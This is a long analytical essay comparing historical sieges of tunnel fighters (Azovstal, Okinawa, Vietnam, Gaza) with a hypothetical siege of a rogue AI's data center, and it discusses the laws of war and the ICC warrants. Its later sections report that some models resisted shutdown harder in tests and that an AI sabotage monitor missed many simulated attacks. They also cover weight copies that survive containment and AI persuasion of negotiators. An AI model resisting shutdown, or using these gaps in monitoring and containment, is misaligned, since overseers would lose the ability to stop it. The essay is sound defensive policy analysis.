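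The soldiers shared their stocks with the civilians, which made the garrison's shortages worse. A thousand civilians staying for 60 days would have accounted for a fifth of all the food needed. If the plant held 112,000 daily rations, as in the earlier example, each fighter would have had nearly half a normal ration without the civilians, instead of just over a third.

The civilians' presence did little to restrain the Russians. Alex Dybko, an English teacher who shared a bunker with the Krylovas, described people fighting fires and trying not to suffocate. Russian forces reportedly began storming the plant on the night the first evacuees arrived in Zaporizhzhia, when hundreds of civilians may still have been inside. The U.S. Army's study mentions the civilians as a complication but attributes Russia's choice of a siege to the likely losses from an assault.

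On balance, the civilians probably shortened the time the garrison held out. Their evacuation also showed that the two sides could keep a local ceasefire. About a week later, the garrison's commanders went out to negotiate under another one.

### Civilians in the caves of Okinawa

On Okinawa, civilians and soldiers hid in the same hills. The local government estimates that about 94,000 civilians died in the battle, nearly as many as Ushijima had in his army. When he withdrew from Shuri at the end of May 1945, he took about 30,000 troops to the southern tip of the island, where more than 100,000 civilians had already taken refuge. Japanese soldiers forced families out of caves the soldiers wanted, and killed some infants whose crying might have revealed a position.

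American troops at a cave mouth usually could not tell who was inside. On 19 June, troops called on the occupants of a cave at Ihara to surrender, and threw in grenades when nobody came out. The cave housed part of a Japanese army hospital. More than 80 of the 96 people inside died, many of them schoolgirls whom the Japanese army had drafted as nurses.

Others died because they feared the Americans. At Chibichiri Cave, near the landing beaches, more than 80 of about 140 villagers died when people killed their relatives and themselves. About 1,000 people in nearby Shimuku Cave survived because two men who had lived in Hawaii persuaded them that the Americans would not harm them.

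The civilians did not change the American method much. Interpreters and loudspeakers saved many people, but the troops still used flame and explosives on caves whose occupants stayed silent. Ushijima's withdrawal lengthened the battle by about three weeks, mainly because it gave his army another line of hills to defend.

### Removing the people above

The Americans tried to solve the problem in Vietnam by removing the inhabitants. On 8 January 1967, the first day of Operation Cedar Falls, helicopters landed troops around Ben Suc, a village of about 3,500 people. The soldiers moved out the villagers, and bulldozers flattened their houses. Engineers then buried about 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of explosives and set them off, hoping to crush any tunnels they had missed. The Viet Cong captain Dang Xuan Teo told WGBH that Ben Suc was "literally wiped out from the map". The whole operation displaced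 about 6,000 people, nearly two-thirds of them children.

The removals deprived the Viet Cong of neighbours who could feed and warn them, and made it easier for commanders to authorize the B-52 raids of 1969. They did not end resistance quickly, because the fighters could leave and return.

In Gaza, tunnels ran beneath homes, mosques, schools and hospitals. Spencer describes the placement as an attempt to use the population as a shield. According to the U.S. Army's study, it made it harder for Israel to destroy tunnels from the air without extensive damage in crowded areas. Israel still bombed such areas. On 31 October 2023 its aircraft struck Jabalia, in northern Gaza, to kill a Hamas battalion commander who Israel said was underground. More than 100 people died, and the Israeli military said buildings had fallen because the tunnels beneath them collapsed.

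Israel repeatedly ordered civilians to leave the areas it was about to attack. This can save lives, but fighters can leave with the crowd. ACLED found in September 2025 that Israel had been unable to screen everyone thoroughly. By then Israel's campaign had pushed the population into three areas that its ground troops did not control, and ACLED estimated that about 10,000 civilians had died since March, mainly in air strikes.

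The search for tunnels also destroyed homes. Israeli troops often demolished buildings before advancing, since any of them might hide a sniper, a bomb or a shaft. More than 40 percent of the demolition incidents ACLED had recorded since the war began took place in the six months after the truce ended. ACLED thought some of the demolition was also meant to clear land for a longer Israeli presence. Gaza's health ministry counts more than 70,000 dead in the war, without separating fighters from civilians, and nobody has worked out how many of them died because of the tunnels.

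### What the law allows

Under the rule of distinction in the laws of war, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A tunnel that fighters use is a military objective even if it runs under a house, but the people living above it are still civilians.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law sets no numerical ratio. Commanders are judged by what they knew or should have known beforehand, and they must take feasible precautions, such as choosing a smaller bomb or giving a warning. Killing a battalion commander may justify more risk to bystanders than collapsing an empty passage, which may justify very little.

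Defenders may not take hostages or use civilians to shield a position. If they do, the attacker must still count those civilians when judging proportionality. The attacker may move people out of danger, but must give them shelter and food and let them return once the reason for moving them has passed.

A siege can be lawful if it is directed at enemy fighters, who may be starved, but using starvation against civilians as a method of warfare is unlawful. The besieger should try to agree with the other side on evacuating children and wounded, sick and elderly people. It must let impartial relief reach the civilians who remain, though it may inspect the supplies. Civilians who refuse to leave keep their legal protection.

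Lawyers disagree most about places where fighters and civilians share the same supplies. On a narrow reading, a besieger violates the ban on starvation only if it intends to starve civilians. Otherwise, their hunger counts as incidental harm and is judged under the proportionality rule. On a broader reading, a besieger violates the ban if it knowingly cuts off food from a mixed population. This question mattered much less in the Rafah siege of late 2025, because few civilians remained near the trapped fighters.

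### Food for Gaza

The restrictions on food entering Gaza affected about 2.1 million people. Before the war, about 500 trucks a day entered the territory, mostly carrying commercial goods. According to ACLED, the average fell to 116 a day during the first 16 months of fighting, and Israel then stopped all aid for 78 days, from 2 March to 18 May 2025.

Such a blockade is a poor way to starve fighters. At 500 grams of dry food each, 2.1 million people need 1,050 tonnes a day, or about 53 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each. If Hamas had 20,000 fighters, they would need only 10 tonnes a day. For all 78 days they would need 780 tonnes, or 39 truckloads, which they could have stored underground in advance. Everyone else would have needed about 81,000 tonnes. The fighters were also armed, so they were likely to be among the last to go hungry.

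On 22 August 2025 the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the UN-backed system for measuring hunger, found famine in the governorate that includes Gaza City. It estimated that more than half a million people across Gaza faced catastrophic hunger. Netanyahu called the finding "an outright lie". Israeli officials said the IPC had used incomplete data and lowered its threshold for child malnutrition. The IPC had measured children's arms instead of weighing them, as its existing rules allowed, and arm measurements require a different threshold. Its evidence on deaths was weaker because Gaza's records were incomplete and it had to infer part of the total.

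In December 2025, after two months of ceasefire and larger deliveries, the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine, but it classed the whole territory as an emergency, one level below famine.

Israel justified the 78-day halt by accusing Hamas of stealing aid. A U.S. government analysis in June 2025 found no evidence that Hamas was systematically looting American-funded aid, and senior Israeli officials told the New York Times they had no proof of systematic theft from the UN. ACLED thought Hamas had probably diverted some aid by other means. The law allows a party to refuse a shipment if it has serious reasons to fear diversion, but it is hard to justify stopping all food to an entire population on that basis.

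Israel's restrictions hurt Hamas financially by cutting off revenues that included about $30 million a month in customs and duties at the Rafah crossing. But ACLED concluded that using aid as leverage had deepened civilian suffering without making Hamas surrender.

### The arrest warrants

On 21 November 2024 the International Criminal Court (2024) issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, who had been defence minister until earlier that month. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had committed a war crime by using starvation as a weapon, and that they had also committed murder, persecution and other inhumane acts, which the Court treats as crimes against humanity. They also found reasonable grounds to hold both responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians, but the evidence supported findings on only two incidents. "Reasonable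 grounds" is the standard for an arrest warrant, and it is much lower than the standard for a conviction.

The starvation charge covers 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024, which was before the halt of 2025 and the famine finding. The judges could not identify a clear military need for the restrictions on aid. They noted that Israel had often increased aid in response to international pressure or American requests, but not by enough. The prosecutor had also alleged extermination, but the judges did not find that all the elements of that crime were met.

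The Court also issued a warrant for Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's armed wing, for crimes that included murder and hostage-taking on 7 October. It closed the case after Hamas confirmed his death in January 2025.

Israel denies committing war crimes and rejects the Court's authority. It called the warrants an antisemitic attack on democracies defending themselves against terrorism (Schifrin, *War crimes court issues warrants for Netanyahu and former Israeli defense minister*, 2024). Its main legal argument is that Palestine is not a sovereign state and so cannot give the Court jurisdiction over Israelis (Opinio Juris, *The PTC Decisions on Israel’s Legal Challenges to the Arrest Warrants*, 2024). The judges answered that Palestine had joined the Court in 2015 and that the Court did not need Israel's consent.

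In April 2025, appeals judges ordered the lower chamber to rule on that question again because it had not dealt sufficiently with Israel's right to bring the challenge, according to a summary republished by the United Nations. The warrants remained in force. In December 2025, the appeals judges rejected a separate Israeli challenge to the investigation, Reuters (2025) reported. Just Security noted that two motions were still pending after that ruling. One concerned jurisdiction, and the other sought to disqualify the prosecutor, Karim Khan, and cancel the warrants he had requested.

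The Court's member states removed Khan on 24 July 2026 over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies (Quell, 2026, *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor*). Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, said Khan had pursued "politicized and outrageous" warrants to distract from those allegations (i24NEWS, 2026, *ICC member states oust chief prosecutor Karim Khan over rape allegations*). Whatever Khan's motives were, three judges had reviewed the evidence and unanimously approved the warrants.

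The United States imposed sanctions on the whole Court on 9 October 2026 and gave American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that either the Court would end its threats "or we will end the ICC" (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). The Court said it would continue its work. On 21 November 2026, two years after the warrants, the Russian-language site IsraelInfo reported that Netanyahu and Gallant were still wanted and that neither had been brought to The Hague.

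## What besieging a rogue AI's data center would involve

Nobody has besieged a data center to stop a rogue AI, and researchers have written little about how such a siege might work. Suppose a rogue AI runs on computers in a hardened underground site, and armed guards or locked blast doors keep the authorities out. The authorities have surrounded the site, but they cannot destroy it or do not want to.

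Most data centers would never need a siege because they are ordinary buildings. The operator could switch off the machines, or the police could go in and do it. A siege is worth considering only if both fail.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. He sorts the measures against it into three classes. The mildest disrupt at most a single data center. The next restrict networks and groups of data centers, and the most severe shut down power and other critical infrastructure over wide areas, with catastrophic consequences. He expects few cases in between, since an incident too big for one facility would probably involve many. A siege therefore suits an early stage, when the system still depends on computers the authorities can identify.

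### Measures against an AI that has already spread

Vermeer (2025) studied the later stage for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* assesses three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against a system spread around the world.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power lines below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

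The second option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, and a capable AI might not need the names. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables, which Vermeer considers infeasible.

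The third is to release specialized AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work, but they are speculative. A program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out localized measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, but says they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if the authorities could identify specific targets.

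### What the authorities could cut

A hypothetical site uses 1.2 megawatts (MW), a sixth of it for cooling. Each AI server holds eight chips and draws 10 kilowatts, so the site can run 100 servers with 800 chips, which is small for a modern AI data center. It also has 100,000 litres of diesel and 100,000 litres of cooling water. The table gives rough times for each cut on its own.

| What the authorities cut | Time until it has an effect | What could delay the effect |
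|---|---|---|
| Data links | seconds | a link they missed |
| Cooling equipment | minutes to an hour | spare units, a lighter computing load |
| Grid power | none while the generators run | batteries, generators |
| Cooling water | about 2 days | coolers that use no water |
| Diesel | 13 days | deliveries, a lighter computing load |
| Engine oil and filters | 2 to 3 weeks | stores, spare generators |
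| Food for the staff | weeks | stores, a small crew |
| Replacement chips | months or years | spares |

The authorities should cut the data links before the power, because batteries and generators would keep the computers running after a power cut while the links were still open. They should start with the fastest cables, since a 1-terabyte file of model weights takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and three months at 1 megabit per second. But even a slow link can carry instructions, so engineers would have to find every cable, antenna and satellite dish. This is similar to finding every shaft of a tunnel network, although telephone companies' records and the builders' plans would help.

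Stopping the cooling is the fastest way to stop the computers, since they turn nearly all their electricity into heat. A megawatt would warm 1,000 cubic metres of air by about 50 degrees Celsius in a minute, though in practice walls and equipment would absorb some of the heat and slow the rise. The consultancy BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* describes a case, which may be only illustrative, in which servers began shutting down within forty minutes of a break-in that disrupted the cooling. An ordinary data center has its coolers on the roof or beside the building. A hardened site may keep its pumps and chillers inside, but it must still release the heat outside.

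Cooling water matters only if the site cools itself by evaporation. Removing 1.2 MW of heat that way takes about 43,000 litres of water a day, more than five times the volume of fuel. A site with dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, uses almost no water.

Replacement chips would matter least. If a tenth of the 800 chips failed each year, the site would lose about seven in a month's siege. The generators are a more urgent problem because engines that run nonstop typically need someone to put in new oil and filters every few hundred hours.

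The staff may decide the outcome before any supply runs out, because they can leave, open the doors or switch off the machines. They may not know what they have been protecting. The authorities could send former employees to persuade them, as the Americans sent prisoners to persuade those still holding out on Okinawa. They would also have to offer the staff a believable promise of safety, as the Azovstal commanders demanded. Anyone the system has locked inside is a hostage, and cutting the air or cooling would endanger them.

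### Fuel in place of food

After the authorities cut the grid, diesel takes the place of food in the siege arithmetic. The number of days it lasts is

T = S × e / (24 × P)

where S is the stock in litres, e is the energy the generators get from each litre and P is the power the site uses. A typical value of e is 3.75 kilowatt-hours, so a 1,200-kilowatt site burns 7,680 litres a day.

| Change | Days that 100,000 litres lasts |
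|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| The site halves its power on the first day | 26 |
| The site halves its power after 10 days | 16 |
| The site cuts its power to a tenth on the first day | 130 |
| One 30,000-litre tanker gets through | 17 |
| A tanker gets through every 4 days | 555 |

The figure of 130 days is somewhat too high, because generators burn more fuel per unit of electricity at low power. A site running on a tenth of its normal power can do only about a tenth of its normal computing, which is a serious loss unless the system's work can be delayed.

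Supplying the data center by air would be difficult but possible. An Mi-8 helicopter carrying 4 tons of diesel would bring enough to run it for about 15 hours. The 64 tons that Ukraine's helicopters could have carried to Azovstal would run the data center for ten days.

Bigger sites are much easier to starve of fuel. A 100 MW data center burns 640,000 litres a day, or 21 tanker loads, and few operators could store enough for a long siege. A small site with its own power source would be the hardest to starve. A hydroelectric plant or a nuclear reactor inside the ring would make the fuel calculation irrelevant. Solar panels would help the defenders less, since running 1.2 MW around the clock would take batteries for the night and roughly 8 MW of panels, covering about 8 hectares in the open.

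Cutting off a whole region's electricity would be a poor way to besiege one data center, because hospitals and homes would lose power at once while the data center ran on its generators. The blockade of Gaza had a similar flaw.

### Which tunnel methods carry over

Most of the methods that armies have used against tunnels have a counterpart at a data center.

| Against tunnels | Against a data center | Does it carry over? |
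|---|---|---|
| Finding shafts | Finding the site and all its links | Partly: heat is easy to find, links are harder |
| Bombing | Bombing coolers, generators and power lines | Yes, if they are exposed |
| Clearing | Entering and switching off the machines | Yes |
| Demolishing | Removing or destroying chips and disks | Yes, and the job is much smaller |
| Sealing entrances | Closing vents and cutting data links | Yes, while the computers are running |
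| Flooding | Flooding the computer rooms | Yes, but it endangers anyone inside |
| Starving | Cutting off fuel and cooling water | Yes, unless the site makes its own power |
| Guarding the exits | Stopping people, deliveries and data | Only if no exit leaks |

Sealing would work better against a data center than it did against Iran's missile bases. Missiles can sit behind a collapsed entrance for months, but a running data center needs open vents. Its generators alone take in at least 78,000 cubic metres of air a day and must expel their exhaust. The defenders would have to reopen a blocked vent within minutes or hours. If the AI shut down most of its computers, though, the vents would matter much less.

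Demolition is also easier, because 100 servers fit in a few rows of cabinets, while engineers demolishing tunnels in Gaza face hundreds of kilometres of them. If the servers were under 100 metres of rock, however, attackers using bombs would have to rely on functional defeat, which means putting the site out of use without destroying it.

The authorities could judge the effect of besieging a data center more easily than the effect of bombing a tunnel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that one country could check whether another had turned off a data center by measuring the site's power draw, identifying its backup generators, and perhaps using thermal cameras. A site running at full power gives off 1.2 MW of heat, so a cold site is probably idle. The paper also warns that unplugging a whole data center can disrupt important computing unrelated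 to AI, so it recommends housing the two separately.

An idle data center is still dangerous, because the model weights stay on the disks when the power goes off. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes the threat. If the authorities lift containment before neutralization is complete, the danger returns to roughly its original level. A siege would therefore have to end with somebody going in to seize or destroy the disks, and any copies held elsewhere would still remain.

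### Deciding who the enemy is

In 2025 RAND ran four two-hour exercises in which players acted as the U.S. president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the scenario, "Robot Insurgency". At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

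In the first part, the players could not tell whether a rogue AI or a hostile state was behind the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, which a government could hardly request while mobilizing against China.

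They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that might be compromised. This favors a siege as an early measure because the authorities can reverse it, unlike an air strike. They can cut a site's links before they know who is using it and reconnect them if they were wrong.

The players found that they lacked much of what such a step would need. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, ways to work with companies to shut down particular systems, and communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask for than of what would work. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations, and the scenario assumed that the AI had already spread far beyond one site.

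Someone would also have to order the siege in time. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no shared framework for analysing the risk. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend measures including regular drills, tracking of computing resources and containment methods that developers can use quickly.

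*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, signs of deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and few ways to contain the system remain. By then there might be no single site left to besiege, so a government would need its plans and legal powers ready well before level 5.

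### Off-switches and chips that need a licence

AI companies are building faster ways to stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI uses an AI monitor to alert staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic also uses AI to watch for sabotage. It tested its monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten trials and missed half of the 40 in all ten.

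Such measures might make a siege unnecessary, but they would help little during one because the authorities would no longer control the software inside the data center. Researchers have therefore proposed building an off-switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence.

A licence that expires works better than an order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that whoever holds a chip can block a stop signal from reaching it. A chip with an expiring licence stops if no renewal arrives, so blocking signals won't keep it running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that such licences could work even at a site with no internet connection.

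A besieger could treat the licence as one more supply that runs out. If each licence lasted seven days, every chip in the refuge would stop within a week of the last renewal, even if the site had fuel for a year. Running the chips more slowly would make the licence last longer only if it expired after a set number of calculations, as it would under some of the proposals, rather than after a set number of days.

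*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests licences that last for days, so that an ordinary network failure doesn't disable chips that people depend on. Longer licences are safer for those users but let a refuge run longer. The keys used to issue licences must be very secure, since a thief could issue unlimited licences and losing every key would disable the chips permanently. The paper recommends requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and keeping backup keys in different places.

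The main weakness of hardware controls is timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such controls, notes that new chips usually take years to design and make, and longer still to replace the old ones. A refuge stocked with today's chips would be unaffected. Cloud companies can already refuse to serve a customer, but according to the review, this doesn't affect computers the customer keeps on its own premises, which a refuge would probably have.

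Gruetzemacher suggests similar safeguards for other equipment. Robots would need regular authorization from computers under human control. Large power stations and grids would keep a physical shutdown that people could use and no cyberattack could bypass.

### Why the host state's consent is decisive

A data center on a foreign military base would be much harder to besiege because the base already has fences, guards, air defences and fuel. A 1.2 MW site burns 7,680 litres of fuel a day, about what four American M1 tanks carry, so an army could supply it for years at negligible cost.

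The host government could end the same siege in an afternoon, because it controls the power lines, the cables, the fuel depot and the troops at the gate. If it agreed that the system was dangerous, it could cut off the power, communications and fuel, or send its own soldiers in.

Without that consent, outsiders would have to attack the base or surround it, and either could start a war. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which any of the council's five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto. Gruetzemacher accepts that no country could manage a major incident across borders without getting other governments' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Cutting data cables outside the host's territory might be less dangerous, but it would leave the links inside the country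 intact and could disrupt its whole economy.

A host might refuse because it doubted that the system had gone rogue, or suspected that a rival had invented the story to disable the host's best computers. It might also think that it still controlled the system and value what the system could do. As at Tora Bora, the besiegers would depend on people whose interests differed from theirs.

The most promising offer would let the host shut the site down itself. Foreign observers could check the power draw and heat from outside without seeing the rest of the base. This would protect military secrets, but it would not prove that the host had destroyed the disks. The two sides would need to agree on some form of inspection to verify that.

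### What the US-China incident channel could do

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in almost the same words, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

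The channel could help with the attribution problem from the RAND exercises. If a rogue system attacked American networks from a Chinese base, Washington could send Beijing the evidence and ask whether it knew what was running there. Beijing could deny involvement, but Washington might not believe it. Beijing could also cut the site's links, which Washington could partly verify. Players in all four exercises said they wanted such a back channel in place before a crisis began.

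The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that a dedicated channel would improve on these in speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. Expertise matters because a general who answers the telephone may not know which cables to cut, and resilience matters because a rogue AI might have compromised the ordinary networks.

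Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Such meetings could settle in advance what counts as evidence, who has the authority to isolate a site and how observers would confirm that it was off. Lawfare, an American legal publication, similarly argues that hotlines should help governments respond to and contain AI incidents, since prevention may fail.

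The channel covers only the United States and China, and it cannot make either government consent. If the refuge were on a base in a third country, Washington and Beijing could jointly press that country's government, but that government would still decide who could enter the base.

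## Where the comparison between fighters and an AI fails

Even if a host government let the authorities into the base, they would still need to know whether the system existed anywhere else. Unlike Osama bin Laden at Tora Bora, model weights can be in several places at once, so capturing one site stops the system only if no copy runs elsewhere.

### Copies

Developers routinely copy a model's weights. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a large model puts many instances of the weights on different hardware and saves many intermediate versions. Extra copies therefore probably exist before anything goes wrong. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because even a developer that had deleted every copy might not be able to prove it.

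The damage to Amazon's data centers in the Persian Gulf shows how much a second copy matters, since customers with backups elsewhere could carry on. Iranian drones hit two of the centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, Fortune (2026) reported. In September Amazon said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

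The best reply is that a copy on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. But a few chips do little work. If the besieged site has 800 chips, as in the earlier example, a copy on one eight-chip server has a hundredth of the site's computing power. We can only guess whether that would be enough to be dangerous, because it depends on how capable the system is.

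The besieger should therefore look for copies during the siege and keep control of the large data centers where a copy could do the most harm. The search has to find every copy. If there were 20 and searchers had a 95 percent chance of finding each, they would find all of them only 36 percent of the time.

### A machine that is only switched off

Thirst drove fighters out of the tunnels at Rafah, but cutting a computer's power only switches it off. Anyone who restored the power months later could start the same system again, so in this respect a switched-off AI is more like one of Iran's buried missiles than a fighter.

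On the other hand, an AI without power can't plan, make repairs or follow what the besiegers are doing, whereas the hungry men at Rafah could still attack a tank. Its information also goes out of date as people change passwords and fix the weaknesses it knew about. Barnett also describes inspectors from rival states confirming that chips have no power, which is much easier than confirming that no copy of a model survives.

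Guards therefore have to stay until people have gone in and removed the disks and chips. A government that withdrew them because the site looked inactive would repeat the American mistake at Cu Chi.

Damaging the building is not a safe substitute for going in. Amazon took six months to announce which data it had permanently lost in its damaged data centers, even though it owned them, and a besieger looking at a burnt-out building from outside would know less than Amazon did.

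### Hunger, fear and the people around the system

Human resistance can collapse suddenly, as it did on Okinawa once the Japanese lost their last defensible hills. An AI, by contrast, needs no food, and nobody has shown that it feels fear. If the besiegers reduced its power supply, it would presumably keep operating but do less work.

Threats could make a rogue AI resist harder. In tests described in *How to Count AIs* (2026), some models tried harder to avoid shutdown when researchers told them no other copy existed. These were short experiments, so applying their results to a siege is conjecture.

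The people an AI's refuge depends on can still get hungry and frightened, and its staff, suppliers and guards can change their minds about helping. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems among its emergency measures. Such a campaign would be more likely to work if it included evidence of what the system had done, but it would achieve nothing at a locked site with nobody inside.

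The absence of fear might also help the besieger. The Azovstal commanders refused a surrender offer in April 2022 because they expected to die in captivity. A system with no such fear might accept a shutdown if that served its aims. There is no evidence either way, so a besieger shouldn't plan on it.

### Bargaining with a persuasive opponent

Talks ended the siege of Azovstal, but an AI may sway the people who negotiate with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, exchanged typed messages with a persuader and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than that. Coaching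 the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

In the final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after the conversation. Those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

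These results may overstate the danger to a besieger. The participants were paid volunteers, not professional negotiators, and they were talking to strangers with little at stake. Negotiators who knew they were dealing with a rogue system would be more suspicious. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this would offer little protection if the staff inside the refuge talked to the system every day.

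Based on the experiments, the besieger should accept only short written messages, with a delay before each one. It also seems sensible to have people outside the talks check every claim and make the decisions, but nobody has tested this arrangement against a rogue AI.

A deal with an AI would also be hard to verify. Russia could count the men who walked out of Azovstal, but an AI that offered to surrender its data center could not prove that it had given up every copy of itself. The authorities should therefore not restore a data link or hand over anything else of value in return.

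### Services in place of captives

Hamas traded its captives for pauses in the fighting. A rogue AI might have similar leverage without captives if banks or hospitals relied on it or on the data center where it ran.

When Iran attacked Amazon's data centers, banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Some people could not pay for a taxi or check their bank balance, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Cutting the power to a similar site would cause the same disruption, and the public might blame the besieger. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that such dependence creates pressure to keep a dangerous system running. Barnett expects the cost of restraining AI to grow as economies and armed forces come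 to rely on it.

Unlike a captive, a service can have a substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fallback systems make switching off less harmful. Amazon said most of its affected customers had moved elsewhere before it declared their data lost. But moving takes time, and during a crisis the authorities would have to choose between cutting the links at once and leaving them open while hospitals switched over. They would not face that choice if hospitals and banks had arranged and tested fallbacks beforehand.

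Amazon's customers mostly needed storage and computing, which other companies also sell, so the outage is a poor guide to what would happen if people depended on something only the rogue AI could do.

### What makes an AI easier to besiege

A large AI system is much more conspicuous than a group of fighters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle.

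Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the chillers removing heat from large data centers are hard to hide and help analysts estimate a site's capacity from satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that infrared images could also help find undeclared sites.

A working data center can't keep quiet the way fighters in a finished tunnel can, because its fans and compressors make noise and shake the ground. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), these signals are especially helpful for underground sites, though better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country. All of these signs weaken as a site gets smaller, since many ordinary buildings use as much power as a small data center. The besieger therefore has less of an advantage against a small copy than against the main site.

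The data center equipment an AI runs on is also fragile and fixed in place, whereas a fighter can move to another shaft. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said of data centers: "If you knock out some of the chillers you can take them fully offline." At Amazon's sites, the water used to fight fires caused further damage.

Amazon's repairs took far longer than those at Iran's missile bases, where crews had cleared most of the struck entrances within three months. After six months Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. A refuge inside a mountain would be harder to damage than Amazon's unhardened buildings, but its chillers and chips would be no easier to replace.

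People have to make those repairs. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that, after the first strikes, Amazon said recovery required a careful assessment of its operators' safety. At Cu Chi almost anyone could help dig out a passage, but replacing a chiller takes technicians, parts and a usable road. A besieger who controls the road can keep out the technicians and parts. Capable repair robots would reduce this advantage, though they would also need parts.

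### Whom delay favours

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. The mildest class, "deviation", covers minor harm that people can easily contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. A "strict" loss is permanent, as in human extinction. Of the 12 published scenarios that were concrete enough to price, eight were bounded and four strict. A rogue AI confined to one besieged site would cause a bounded loss of control at worst, but nobody could be sure of that if copies were running elsewhere.

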